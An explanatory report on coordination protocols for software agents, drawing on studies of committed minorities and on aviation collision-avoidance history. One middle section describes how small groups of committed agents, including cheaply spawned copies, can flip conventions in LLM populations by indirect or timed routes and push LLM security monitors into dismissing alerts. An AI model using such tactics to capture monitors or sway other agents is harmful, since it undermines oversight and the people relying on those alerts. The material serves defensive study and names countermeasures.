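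The model also assumes that rule-breakers know about the punishment and choose whatever brings them the highest expected payoff. If so, nobody breaks the rule and the punishers never have to act. A developer who has never heard of the rule, or whose agent has a fault, will not respond to the threat. Brafman and Tennenholtz concluded that a controlled agent cannot teach an agent that learns from experience to obey when even the lowest payoff for breaking the rule is higher than the highest payoff for obeying it. Teaching may be possible in a prisoner's dilemma, but not if the controlled agent always makes the same move. In *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) propose that the system assess the kind of disobedience before responding. It would sanction trolls and ignore their actions when revising its rules, but it would record some other violations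 as a sign that a rule needs reform.

### How a committed minority changes a convention among people

Some rules give an agent no reason to break them once others follow them. For example, if all the other agents in a market write dates with the day first, an agent gains nothing by putting the month first. Such a rule is a convention, and agents follow it because they expect others to. A minority can change a convention without punishing anyone, by using an alternative so persistently that others start to expect it.

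Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested this with 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members met in random pairs, looked at a picture of a face and typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Each person saw only their partner's answer, yet every group soon settled on a single name. The researchers then added a few confederates who always used a different name.

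The largest minority that failed to spread the new name made up 21% of its group, and the smallest that succeeded made up 25%. Where the minority was too small, an average of 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end. With minorities of 25% to 27%, between 72% and 100% had adopted it. In one pair of groups that differed by a single confederate, the minority succeeded only in the group with the extra one.

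Centola and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which people choose the name that would have matched most of their recent partners. People in the experiment behaved roughly as if they remembered their last 12 meetings. If 25% of the group always uses the new name, an ordinary member has only about a 1.4% chance of encountering it in more than half of 12 meetings. But members who do encounter it that often switch for a while, which makes the new name more common and leads others to switch. If the group that always uses the new name is below the critical size, those who switch soon meet enough people using the old name to switch back.

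In the model, this tipping point is 24.3% for large groups. It is lower if people have shorter memories, and stays well below 50% even if they remember more than 100 meetings. Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not a universal value. Other estimates vary widely. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, cite theoretical thresholds of 10% to 40%, and observations in which minorities as small as 0.3% set off linguistic and social changes.

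### Committed minorities among language models

Ashery and colleagues ran a similar naming game with language models in place of people. The models also settled on shared conventions, and committed minorities could overturn them. The critical size of the minority depended on which convention was in place and which one the minority promoted. It ranged from zero, where the population changed by itself, to more than half of the agents.

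Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, measured these differences using four models with between 3 billion and 32 billion parameters. They built each population from copies of a single model. In every round, two agents each chose a word, gaining 100 points if the words matched and losing 50 if they did not. Each agent remembered only its last three meetings. The researchers then calculated the critical minority for every pair of words in a large population, using a mathematical model that they checked against simulations.

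In the population of DeepSeek agents, a committed group of 3% could replace one word with another, but the reverse change took more than 63%. The thresholds for a different pair were closer, at 21% and 29%. Some changes were impossible whatever the size of the committed group. No word earned a higher reward than any other, so the differences come from the models' biases and from how these build up as agents interact.

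These imbalances make indirect attacks possible. Suppose that moving a population directly from convention A to convention B takes 40% of the agents, moving it from A to C takes 15%, and moving it from C to B takes 20%. A group of 20% of the agents can then move the population to B through C, but not directly. Flint and colleagues found such routes in all four populations, including some to conventions that no minority could have established directly. However, fewer than 10% of routes through a single intermediate convention took less total effort than the direct change.

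Timing can also let an attacker succeed with a smaller group. In one case, promoting the target word from the start would have taken a committed group of 17% of the population. A group of 14% succeeded by promoting an intermediate word just long enough to unsettle the old one and then switching to the target. If the group switched too late, the population settled on the intermediate word instead. The same few conventions kept appearing as intermediate steps, so a defender would know which ones to watch.

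In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, Magistrali and Shani (2026) had twelve copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, act as security monitors and decide in pairs whether to pass an alert on for investigation or dismiss it. They replaced between one and six of the copies with committed agents, which always voted to dismiss. In the main scenario, where the evidence was ambiguous, the remaining agents' average probability of dismissing the alert rose from about 53% with no committed agents to 61% with two, 66% with four and 68% with five.

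This is a gradual shift, not a tipping point. Magistrali and Shani found that the average returned close to its original level once they replaced the committed agents with honest ones, whether the pressure had lasted five rounds or thirty. They also tracked "capture", in which at least 75% of the honest agents choose to dismiss for three rounds in a row. In all four runs where they removed the committed agents without replacing them, the remaining agents left capture but later fell back into it for a time. The samples were too small to establish whether there is a critical minority for capture.

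An explicit rule against dismissing an alert with a missing record made a large difference. With that rule in the agents' instructions, the average probability of dismissal was about 1%. Six committed agents out of twelve did not noticeably change it by voting alone, and raised it to only about 5% when they also gave persuasive reasons. Sharing the honest agents' reasoning was less dependable. It reduced the effect of an attack, but in one test it also made the agents more willing to dismiss alerts from the start, and capture came earlier.

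The two studies probably differ because agents in the naming game have no reason to prefer a word except that others use it, whereas an alert comes with evidence that continues to influence each agent whatever its partners do. If so, a minority could more easily overturn an arbitrary choice, such as the order in which agents state their bids, than a rule with a reason the agents can check themselves.

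Both studies may overstate how much agents follow each other in practice, because the agents were told they would earn points for matching their partner. Commercial agents usually have a task from their own user and no reward for agreement. The models were also much smaller than those behind the leading commercial agents, and every population consisted of copies of one model, which share the same leanings. Magistrali and Shani tried three other model families, but those models' answers varied too little to test the predictions. Nobody can yet give a reliable threshold for a market where many different models interact.

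The number of agents needed also depends on which agents interact. In most of these experiments, any agent could meet any other. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) cites earlier work in which well-connected members of a network spread conventions and the tipping point shifted when each member had few contacts. A marketplace's own agent, which deals with everybody, might therefore have influence far beyond its share of the population.

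### Establishing a protocol or overturning one

A group of adopters well short of a majority could establish a protocol in this way, provided that the other agents can use it and tend to copy what recently worked. Like Centola's confederates, the adopters would have to keep using the protocol even with partners that do not. An adopter that falls back to the older format whenever its partner prefers it puts no pressure on that partner to switch.

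An agent committed to a new convention does badly at first. With the payoffs that Flint and colleagues used, a committed agent in a 25% minority would match only a quarter of its partners at the start and lose an average of 12.5 points per meeting, while an agent that kept to the old convention would gain 62.5. Centola's confederates worked for the researchers, so they did not have to care about such losses. A company's customers would care, so committed agents are more likely to come from a large developer or a sponsor with money to spend than from scattered small firms.

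A hostile group can use the same method against a protocol that already works, and may find it easier to gather the numbers. In an open market with 300 ordinary agents, an attacker would need 100 committed agents to make up 25% of the total, but only ten to exceed 3%. One operator can start a hundred copies of an agent far more easily than anyone can recruit a hundred people. IDs help only if they show that the copies have the same operator. If the attacker can register a new web address for each copy, the copies will look like a hundred independent participants.

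Developers can protect their agents by hard-coding the protocol, so that an agent keeps its format and safety rules even when its recent partners change theirs. Then no minority of other agents, hostile or well-meaning, can get these agents to switch. They adopt a new protocol only if their developers decide to, and developers are more likely to weigh its advantages and disadvantages than to copy whoever they dealt with most recently.

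## Collision avoidance between equipped and unequipped aircraft

Airliners carry a hard-coded coordination protocol in their collision-avoidance system, TCAS II, which queries nearby aircraft by radio. When two aircraft with the system are about to collide, it instructs one crew to climb and the other to descend. Many helicopters and small aircraft don't have TCAS II, and some have no transponder either, so its designers had to decide how it should handle aircraft with only a transponder and aircraft with neither.

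### What each device contributes

Transponders answer queries from ground radars and other aircraft. *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on a 2025 collision near Washington, describes three relevant transponder modes. A Mode A reply contains a temporary four-digit code, which a controller may assign. Mode C adds the aircraft's altitude, measured from air pressure. Mode S adds a unique 24-bit address and lets two aircraft coordinate their manoeuvres.

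TCAS II sends its own queries, so it works without help from the ground. It produces two kinds of alert. A traffic advisory warns the crew to look for another aircraft, and airlines train crews not to manoeuvre on that warning alone. A resolution advisory is an instruction to climb, descend or adjust vertical speed. Crews must follow it promptly, even if a controller has told them to do something else.

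ADS-B Out broadcasts an aircraft's satellite-derived position, altitude and speed at least once a second, without needing a query. ADS-B In receives these broadcasts and usually shows them on a display, sometimes with spoken warnings, but it gives no manoeuvre instructions. American rules require ADS-B Out in most controlled airspace, but not ADS-B In.

Ground stations fill some of the gaps. If an aircraft has a Mode C or Mode S transponder but no ADS-B Out, a station can broadcast the aircraft's position from radar. Stations also translate between the two radio frequencies that ADS-B Out uses in the United States, so aircraft on different frequencies can appear on each other's displays.

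### Why TCAS II loses function in steps

The table shows what happens when an aircraft with TCAS II meets another aircraft. It follows guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), as reproduced by the NTSB.

| Equipment on the other aircraft | Alert to the TCAS II crew | Alert to the other crew |
|---|---|---|
| No transponder, or transponder off | None | None |
| Transponder without altitude | Traffic warning only | None |
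| Transponder with altitude, no TCAS | Traffic warning and manoeuvre instruction | None |
| TCAS II | Traffic warning and coordinated instruction | Traffic warning and the opposite instruction |

Each step down the list of alerts corresponds to a missing piece of information. Suppose the other aircraft is 3 nautical miles away and gets a tenth of a mile closer every second. TCAS works out the distance from the time a reply takes to arrive, and from several replies it calculates that the two aircraft will be closest in about 30 seconds, which is enough for a traffic warning. Without an altitude, however, the other aircraft could be just above, just below or thousands of feet away, so an instruction to climb might cause a collision. TCAS cannot recommend a turn instead, because it measures direction too imprecisely.

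Now suppose the replies include altitude. The TCAS aircraft is level at 10,000 feet, and the other is at 10,200 feet and descending at 5 feet per second. If neither crew reacts, they will pass 50 feet apart. If the TCAS crew takes five seconds to react and then descends at 25 feet per second, the gap will be 675 feet. Climbing would leave only 575 feet and take the aircraft through the other's altitude, so descending is better. The other crew doesn't need to cooperate, as long as their aircraft continues roughly as before.

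If the other aircraft also has TCAS II and climbs at the same rate, the gap grows to 1,425 feet. But if both aircraft descend, it shrinks to 175 feet, so the instructions have to be opposite. The first system to choose sends its choice over the Mode S link, and the other selects the opposite direction. If both choose the same direction at once, the aircraft with the higher Mode S address reverses its choice.

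MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) simulated 500,000 encounters between aircraft. When both aircraft had TCAS II version 7.1 and both crews followed its instructions, near collisions fell to 1.59% of the number without TCAS. The figure was 12.29% when only one aircraft had TCAS and 9.61% when both had it but one crew didn't respond, so a crew that didn't respond reduced protection almost as much as an aircraft without TCAS.

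TCAS II therefore greatly reduces the risk of collision even when only one aircraft has it, but only because the other carries a transponder, which is a simpler and cheaper device. Suppose every aircraft reports its altitude, half of them have TCAS II, and they meet at random. Using the laboratory's figures, TCAS II would prevent about 68% of near collisions. A system that worked only when both aircraft had it would prevent about 25%, even if it was as effective as TCAS II in those encounters.

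If the other aircraft has no transponder, the crew can only look out of the window. The NTSB cites an FAA estimate that spotting an aircraft, recognising the danger and getting out of its way takes about 12.5 seconds. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, the board's chairwoman, Homendy, cites modelling of daytime flights in which two aircraft approached each other at 120 knots. The chance that a pilot had seen the other aircraft reached 85% only 12 seconds before impact. Traffic alerts help even when they give no instruction, and in field trials they made visual searches about eight times as effective.

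### When one crew follows the system and the other follows a controller

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo jet were at the same altitude over southern Germany, on paths that crossed near Überlingen. Both had TCAS II. An air traffic controller in Zurich, who was working alone and dealing with another aircraft, noticed the conflict late. Forty-three seconds before the collision, the controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend.

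Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who had told them to descend and soon repeated the instruction. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

The two TCAS units had coordinated correctly, but the controller could not see their instructions and did not take in the Boeing crew's radio report that they were descending. The Tupolev's crew had to choose between following TCAS and following the controller, and German investigators found that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. Regulators later clarified that a crew should follow a TCAS instruction over a controller's.

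The accident also shows why a coordinated instruction can be dangerous if only one side follows it. In the example above, an aircraft that carries on leaves a gap of 675 feet, while one that descends against its instruction leaves 175 feet. The laboratory's 9.61% figure applies to crews that did not respond, which is less dangerous than moving against the instruction.

TCAS II can reverse an instruction when the other aircraft doesn't behave as expected, but earlier versions sometimes failed to. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1 using the FAA Fast-Time Encounter* (2009) explains that one purpose of version 7.1 was to correct this logic. The *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report* found that ACAS Xa, a newer system for aeroplanes, improved safety over version 7.1 by 16% to 24% when pilots followed their instructions, and by about 47% when one pilot did not. The NTSB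 reported in January 2026 that no ACAS Xa system was yet in operation.

### The Washington collision of 2025

On the night of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional airliner operating as American Airlines flight 5342 collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) attributes the collision partly to equipment, but also to a helicopter route that passed under an approach path, heavy controller workload and poor oversight by the FAA and the Army.

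| Device | Airliner | Helicopter |
|---|---|---|
| Mode S transponder | Replying | Replying, with a wrong address |
| TCAS | TCAS II | None |
| ADS-B Out | Broadcasting | Installed but not broadcasting |
| ADS-B In | None | Available on tablets |

ADS-B could only show the airliner to the helicopter crew, on their tablets, because the airliner couldn't receive broadcasts and the helicopter couldn't send them. The crew probably wasn't watching the tablets, because pilots usually strapped them to a thigh and flying low at night demanded their full attention. The helmets had no connection for the tablets' sound.

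The helicopter's crew may have believed that it was broadcasting. Army procedures allowed crews to leave ADS-B Out off on sensitive flights and told them not to change transponder modes in the air. The crew nevertheless switched to Mode S about eight minutes before the collision, and Homendy thinks the crew probably did so to make the helicopter visible through ADS-B. The helicopter still did not broadcast, because ADS-B Out was off and another setting was wrong.

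Seven other helicopters in the same battalion had stopped broadcasting in 2023 because of the same wrong setting. The Army had no regular check that would have revealed the problem. An adoption share based on installed devices would have included all eight helicopters.

The NTSB concluded that the missing broadcasts did not cause the accident. The controller could still see the helicopter on radar, and the airliner had no ADS-B In equipment to receive the broadcasts. But the airliner's TCAS detected the helicopter's transponder and gave a traffic warning 19 seconds before the collision.

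This encounter should have produced a manoeuvre instruction for the airliner, according to the equipment table. But TCAS II suppresses these instructions below 900 feet during a descent, and the airliner was at about 450 feet when its traffic warning sounded. The designers added this limit because aircraft waiting on the ground used to trigger instructions in landing aircraft. Mode S can now report whether an aircraft is on the ground, but nobody has lowered the limit. The warning consisted only of the words "Traffic, traffic", and the crew was busy turning towards the runway. The pilots seem to have seen the helicopter about one second before impact.

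The NTSB simulated the warnings that ADS-B In with spoken alerts could have given. The airliner's crew would have heard "Traffic, 12 o'clock, low, three miles, descending" 59 seconds before the collision and a second warning at 35 seconds. The tablet software could have warned the helicopter's crew at 48 seconds, when the helicopter was only 9 feet above the height below which the software makes no sound.

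The simulation used recorded ADS-B data and the radar-based positions that ground stations send out, which could include the helicopter because its transponder was replying. It did not assume that the helicopter was broadcasting ADS-B Out. The airliner's early warnings would therefore have depended on the helicopter's transponder, a working radar and a ground station in range, while the helicopter's warning needed only the airliner's own broadcasts. Neither result shows that the crews would have seen each other in time, since the airliner's pilots would still have had to pick out the helicopter against the city lights.

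MIT Lincoln Laboratory tested changes that would have produced manoeuvre instructions. Lowering the TCAS II limit to 300 feet cut the risk of a near collision in this encounter by more than 65%, and ACAS Xa with the same lower limit cut it by more than 90%. A helicopter version still in development cut the risk by more than 50% with no change to the airliner. The laboratory assumed that pilots obeyed every instruction within five seconds, so these figures are probably optimistic for a crew this busy. Lower limits could also cause more false alarms near runways.

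### Whether pilots trust their displays too much

A traffic display could make pilots less careful about aircraft that don't appear on it. Direct evidence of this is hard to find. The Washington accident is not an example, because the airliner's TCAS detected the helicopter. The FAA warns that pilots can fixate on displays and look outside less, but this warning is not a measurement of how pilots treat aircraft missing from the display.

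After the accident, investigators asked five pilots from the airline about the altitudes at which TCAS suppresses its alerts, and only one correctly gave the limit for manoeuvre instructions. A pilot who doesn't know the limit could assume that no instruction means no danger, but five interviews cannot show how often pilots make that mistake.

There is better evidence of the opposite problem, too many alerts. Kuchar and Drumm (2007), in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, warn that false alarms may lead pilots to distrust the system and ignore its alerts. Homendy cites a study of 607 conflict alerts to air traffic controllers, an estimated 81% to 87% of which were nuisance alerts. A display that showed every unequipped aircraft might therefore still fail if it produced too many warnings.

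### What carries over to software agents

The most useful feature to copy from aviation is the division between a simple layer that nearly every aircraft carries and a more complex one that only some need. A transponder reports its aircraft's position to others but makes no decisions. Coding tools could likewise publish which files an agent has open, even if the agent doesn't implement MPAC. Alice's agent could then avoid the files Bob's agent has open, although the two could not negotiate.

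A platform could also do what the ground stations do and report non-adopters' activity to adopters. If the repository sent MPAC's coordinator a notice of every write, the coordinator would detect that Bob's agent was working on the login files, but not what the agent planned to do next. TCAS has the same problem with an aircraft that has only a transponder. It assumes that the aircraft will continue as it is, checks repeatedly, and changes its instruction if necessary.

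The Überlingen collision is a reason to decide in advance whose instruction takes priority. If a coordinator tells Alice's agent to wait while Alice tells it to proceed, the other agents need to know which instruction it will follow. The helicopters that had stopped broadcasting suggest that someone outside the agent should also check regularly that its announcements arrive.

Non-adopters also need to know when they disrupt adopters. The pilot of an aircraft without TCAS may never find out that it triggered an instruction in an airliner. Homendy reports that one helicopter operator changed its procedures after learning that its aircraft had triggered such instructions near Washington. A repository could similarly notify Bob's developer whenever his agent forced an adopter to redo its work.

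Other features depend on the physical world. Radar can detect an aircraft that sends nothing, though an echo alone gives neither its identity nor its altitude. ACAS X, the family of systems that includes ACAS Xa, can check a broadcast position by querying the transponder, because the reply comes from the aircraft's actual location. A software agent has no physical location to check, and it can act through several accounts at once. A platform's log may record every change without showing who was responsible. If the platform keeps no log or does not share it, other agents have no independent check.

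Aircraft also have simpler choices. Climbing and descending are opposites that every aircraft can recognise, whereas two changes to a program may conflict in ways that no standard pair of moves resolves. Both crews want to avoid a collision, so neither gains by hiding. The two purchasing agents, however, are competing for the same chairs, and the law firm's agent may do better if the hospital's agent doesn't know it is there.

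## How aviation transponders became compulsory

The US government introduced its first transponder requirements in the 1970s and has added others since, usually as a condition of entering certain airspace rather than of owning an aircraft. When it proposed in 1987 and 1988 to make many more aircraft carry altitude-reporting transponders, it received about 100,000 comments and form letters, most of them opposed. Pilots have little reason to hide from each other, but many objected to the price of the equipment or feared losing airspace they had always used.

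| Year of rule | Equipment | Who needs it | Main exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | Transponder, in most places with altitude reporting | Aircraft at high altitude and around the busiest airports | Gliders in some airspace |
| 1988 | Altitude-reporting transponder | Also aircraft within 30 nautical miles of the busiest airports, close to many others, or above 10,000 feet | Gliders, balloons and aircraft without electrical systems, outside the most restricted airspace |
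| 1989 | TCAS | Airliners and smaller turbine-powered passenger aircraft with at least 10 seats | Military, private and cargo aircraft |
| 2010 | ADS-B Out, from 2020 | Aircraft in most controlled airspace | Sensitive government missions |
| Bill of 2026 | ADS-B In, by the end of 2031 | Aircraft that must have ADS-B Out | Special military missions |

### The first requirements

The FAA, which runs air traffic control and writes the rules for aircraft, spent about a decade preparing the first requirement. *Radar Transponder Requirements* (1970), an FAA circular for aircraft operators, lists the steps. The national standard for transponders has included automatic altitude reporting since 1963. In 1965 the FAA gave notice that it would require this equipment by 1975 in positive control areas, the high-altitude airspace where controllers direct every flight. It added altitude reporting to its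 manufacturing standard in 1967, and in 1969 it proposed that the requirement start on 1 January 1973.

The circular gives the growth of traffic as the reason for these changes and mentions no accident. Controllers had only 64 identity codes in the busiest airspace and were running out, and they needed computers to keep track of the aircraft on their screens. The new transponders offered 4,096 codes and sent altitudes that a computer could read. Owners could keep using older transponders in quiet airspace, but the FAA warned that it expected to ban these from more and more busy areas.

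The transponder requirement for positive control areas took effect in 1973. In the Federal Register (1988), the official journal that publishes American regulations, the FAA acknowledged that the requirement had also done some harm. A transponder's reply stands out on a radar screen much more clearly than a plain echo, so controllers became less likely to notice aircraft without transponders. The FAA gave no measurements, but if it was right, partial adoption made non-adopters harder to see than before.

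By early 1987, pilots needed a transponder above 12,500 feet in the 48 contiguous states and in terminal control areas, the blocks of airspace around the busiest airports that no one could enter without a controller's permission. The FAA's *Air Traffic Control Radar Beacon System and Mode S Transponder Requirements* extended the altitude-reporting requirement to the last of these areas from December 1987. Elsewhere, pilots who owned a transponder could leave it off until the FAA issued a rule in December 1985 requiring them to turn it on in all controlled airspace. That rule cost owners nothing because it applied only to equipment they already had.

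Many owners had bought transponders by then. The FAA's figures for California in 1985 imply that about 71% of aircraft had one, though not necessarily one that reported altitude.

### Two collisions over California

On 25 September 1978, a Boeing 727 and a small Cessna collided over San Diego, killing 144 people. Controllers could see both aircraft and their altitudes on radar and had told the airliner's crew about the Cessna. The crew reported seeing it, then lost sight of it. Requiring more aircraft to carry transponders would not have prevented this collision, although a warning system in the airliner's cockpit might have.

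On 31 August 1986, over Cerritos, near Los Angeles, a small Piper entered the terminal control area without permission and hit an Aeroméxico DC-9, killing 82 people. The Piper's transponder did not report altitude. The FAA later explained that such an intruder is easy to overlook because a controller who sees a target without an altitude inside the area's boundaries can reasonably assume that it is passing above or below the area, since it has no permission to be inside.

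The Piper needed altitude-reporting equipment to enter the area legally, but its pilot did not intend to enter. An entry requirement only influences pilots who know they are entering, so the FAA had to require the equipment in the surrounding airspace to make accidental intruders visible too.

### The rule of 1988

In June 1987, the FAA proposed to require altitude reporting within 30 miles of the main airport in 23 terminal areas. In December, Congress passed two laws that called for a broader rule, and in February 1988 the FAA proposed to require altitude reporting in 40-mile circles around more than 250 airports. The first proposal drew about 7,000 comments and 43,000 form letters, and the second drew more than 50,000 comments. Critics, including some members of Congress, thought the second proposal went further than the new laws required.

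The FAA scaled back the plan in its final rule of June 1988. It kept the 30-mile circles around the busiest airports but limited the requirement to a radius of about 10 miles around a second group, an area one-sixteenth that of a 40-mile circle. It added no requirement at most of the remaining airports. The rule also lowered the general altitude limit from 12,500 to 10,000 feet. The FAA expected few objections to this change because most aircraft that flew that high already had the equipment.

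A basic transponder cost about $1,050, and the altitude equipment cost another $850. The FAA estimated that 106,000 aircraft would need new equipment. About 72,000 of them lacked only altitude reporting, while 34,000 needed both. At those prices, owners would pay about $126 million in total. The country then had roughly 200,000 general aviation aircraft (those not flown by airlines or the military), so about half still lacked the full equipment after fifteen years of requirements elsewhere. The FAA acknowledged the expense but pointed out that Congress had ordered the rule without making it depend on cost.

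Owners also doubted that transponders were worth the price. Two private pilots who fly by sight, without a controller's help, gain nothing from each other's transponders. The FAA replied that these pilots would benefit indirectly, because controllers and crews with TCAS could keep other aircraft away from them. The benefit is real, since a collision can kill people in both aircraft, but it depends on equipment that others must buy and operate.

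The FAA answered other objections by making exceptions. Gliders, balloons and aircraft built without an engine-driven electrical system could still fly beneath the restricted blocks of airspace without a transponder. The FAA judged that there were too few of them to disrupt traffic and that balloons were easy to see. Controllers could also still let individual aircraft without transponders into the restricted airspace.

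Some pilots feared that the factories could not make enough equipment in time. Manufacturers were producing 1,800 altitude encoders a month, and the FAA assumed that they would triple this by January 1989. It expected owners to need 53,000 encoders by the first deadline, 1 July 1989, by which time manufacturers would have made 55,800 if the assumption held. The deadline for the smaller circles was the end of 1990, which gave the factories more time.

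### Collision-avoidance equipment for airliners

One of the two laws of December 1987 also required TCAS II on civil passenger aircraft with more than 30 seats. Congress stated in the law's findings, which FAA's *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (1989) reproduces, that TCAS will succeed only to the degree that other aircraft posing a threat report their altitude. Congress therefore required airlines to buy TCAS and private owners to buy the cheaper equipment on which it relies.

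The FAA set a deadline of 30 December 1991 for the larger aircraft. Turbine-powered passenger aircraft with 10 to 30 seats had until February 1995 to install TCAS I, a simpler version that gives warnings but no instructions. The FAA had first proposed TCAS II for those with at least 20 seats, but required only TCAS I after small operators complained about the cost. It also gave them more time because nobody had yet built a TCAS I unit.

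Only 70 parties commented on the proposal, and 33 of them supported it. Foreign airlines and governments were unhappy that the United States was acting before countries had agreed on a technical standard, but foreign airlines still had to comply to fly in American airspace. The rule did not cover the armed forces, private flying or aircraft that carried only cargo.

The FAA estimated that the equipment would cost US airlines $806 million over fifteen years, or roughly $125,000 for each of 6,465 existing and future aircraft. The total, including training and discounted to present value, was $563 million. The FAA expected between two and seven collisions involving large aircraft in that period and valued the benefits of the rule at $207 million to $724 million. These estimates did not settle whether the benefits exceeded the costs, but Congress had already decided the matter. The case was clearer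 for the smaller aircraft, with benefits of $27 million to $97 million and costs of $18 million.

The FAA could not determine how much of the benefit came from TCAS and how much from the transponder rule, and called the two "inextricably linked". The division mattered to the people who paid, because a private owner could spend $850 on an encoder that allowed an airliner's TCAS to give an instruction, and most of the lives the encoder protected would be in the airliner.

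### Where the FAA retreated

The 30-mile circles enclosed many small airports whose users did not want to fly near the large one. In December 1990, the FAA's *Suspension of Certain Aircraft Operations From the Transponder* (1990) suspended the transponder requirement until the end of 1993 for flights to and from specified outlying airports.

The FAA also retreated on Mode S, the type of transponder with a unique address. A 1987 rule required any transponder installed after 1 January 1992 to be of this type, which cost about $1,000 more than the older kind. The FAA's *Air Traffic Control Radar Beacon System and Mode S Transponder Requirements* (1992) withdrew the requirement for private flying because the agency did not expect its Mode S ground stations to be fully working until late 1995.

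### Why owners had to buy ADS-B Out

The next large requirement did not follow a particular collision. FAA's *Automatic Dependent Surveillance--Broadcast (ADS-B) Out Performance Requirements* (2007) proposed the rule, with the stated purpose of letting the FAA follow traffic using aircraft's own broadcasts. FAA's *Automatic Dependent Surveillance—Broadcast (ADS–B) Out Performance Requirements* (2010) made the broadcasts compulsory in high-altitude airspace, around busy airports and in certain other places. Owners had almost ten years to comply, until 1 January 2020.

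Owners had little reason to install ADS-B Out early, because in 2012 it gave them access to no additional airspace and the equipment was likely to become cheaper. In September 2016 the FAA offered a $500 rebate to the first 20,000 owners who installed it in a small single-engine aircraft, at a maximum total cost of $10 million. The rebate covered only part of an installation, which usually cost a few thousand dollars. About half of the rebates were still unclaimed when the offer ended a year later, and the FAA reopened it in October 2018.

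The slow take-up suggests that many owners cared more about when they would lose access than about the rebate for acting early. It does not prove that rebates fail, because this one was small and began more than three years before the deadline.

The FAA did not require ADS-B In, which receives the broadcasts, because it considered a requirement premature while the technical standards for many uses of the receivers were unfinished. As a result, an owner who paid for only ADS-B Out became easier for others to see but received no new information about them. The direct benefits went to the FAA, which got more precise aircraft positions and could rely less on radar, and to pilots with receivers.

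Even when every aircraft broadcasts its position (ADS-B Out), the benefit in the cockpit depends on the share of aircraft that can also receive broadcasts (ADS-B In). Suppose that share is 30% and aircraft meet at random. In 49% of encounters, neither pilot sees the other on an ADS-B display, although both have paid for equipment to broadcast. In 42%, only one pilot sees the other, and in 9%, both do.

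Some aircraft owners have added ADS-B In on their own. ABC News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026) reports that private pilots often use a portable receiver with a tablet, and that some airlines have invested in ADS-B In for newer aircraft. A private pilot can therefore have a display that an airline crew lacks.

### The military exemption

In July 2019, six months before the deadline, the FAA allowed government aircraft to stop broadcasting their position on sensitive missions, because anybody with a cheap receiver can follow an aircraft that does. But the armed forces largely judged for themselves which flights were sensitive. The Army helicopter that collided with flight 5342 was operating without ADS-B Out on a training flight.

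The exemption was hard to defend near a busy airport, where the helicopter shared airspace with airliners that had to broadcast. It also made ADS-B In less useful to everyone else, because receivers had to rely on ground stations to show aircraft that were not broadcasting.

After its investigation, the NTSB recommended that the FAA require ADS-B In, with a display and audible warnings, wherever it requires ADS-B Out. It recommended that the Pentagon apply the same standard to military aircraft. The NTSB had also called for ADS-B In before the collision.

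### The ROTOR and ALERT bills

In response, the Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act in December 2025. The House worked on a separate bill, the ALERT Act. In February 2026 the NTSB (2026) told House leaders that it could not support that bill as introduced, partly because it would not have required ADS-B In on all aircraft that must have ADS-B Out. The House passed a version in April 2026 by 396 votes to 10, and the two chambers then negotiated for months.

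By mid-November lawmakers had agreed on the rules for civilian aircraft. Walsh (2026), in *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*, reports that the rules for military aircraft were still in dispute and that the armed services committees had joined the talks. The airline pilots' union welcomed the civilian agreement but wanted receivers built into the cockpit, with visible and audible alerts, instead of portable devices. On 19 November the chairman of the Senate's aviation subcommittee said he would not be surprised if Congress failed to finish that year (Daleo, 2026, *Congress’ ADS-B Mandate May Not Happen This Year, Senator Says*). At that point 47 of the NTSB's 50 recommendations were still open.

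The negotiators announced a final agreement on 7 December 2026. Aircraft that must carry ADS-B Out would also have to carry and use ADS-B In by 31 December 2031 (Walsh, 2026, *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*). This covers airlines, business jets, private aircraft and the armed forces. Larger aircraft would need built-in systems. Some other aircraft could use portable devices, which would save their owners much of the cost but falls short of what the pilots' union and the NTSB wanted (Daleo, 2026, *Congress Strikes Deal on ADS-B Legislation*).

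The bill would also narrow the military exemption. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026), routine flights, flights to keep pilots in practice and flights carrying other federal officials would no longer qualify. A training flight like the helicopter's would have to broadcast, though special missions could still fly without broadcasting. The FAA would have a year to rewrite its regulations and agreements and would then have to review the exceptions annually. Auditors would compare how often agencies used the exemption before and after the change.

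When the negotiators announced the agreement, both chambers still had to vote on it, probably as part of a large year-end legislative package, and the president had to sign it. Even if it passes, the deadline for ADS-B In will come almost seven years after the collision.

### Tracking and billing

An ADS-B broadcast is public, so a safety requirement also produces a record of where each aircraft goes. Airports and tax authorities can use that record to identify and bill owners. *Consumer Group Targets ADS-B Billing Restriction in ALERT Act* (Ryan, 2026) describes a dispute over Section 105 of the House bill, which would forbid public bodies and companies to use the data to collect money from owners without their consent. The section would also usually prevent officials from opening a civil investigation based on ADS-B data alone. Airports could still charge landing fees, but they would have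 to identify the aircraft another way.

The FAA's administrator told senators in May 2026 that ADS-B was meant for safety, not for collecting fees. The private pilots' association AOPA supports the restriction, and Montana, Florida and Louisiana have adopted their own. Consumer Action for a Strong Economy, a campaign group, calls Section 105 a tax break for private jet owners and argues that states and cities would lose revenue. The Congressional Budget Office expects the losses to be small. Walsh's account of the December agreement does not mention the restriction.

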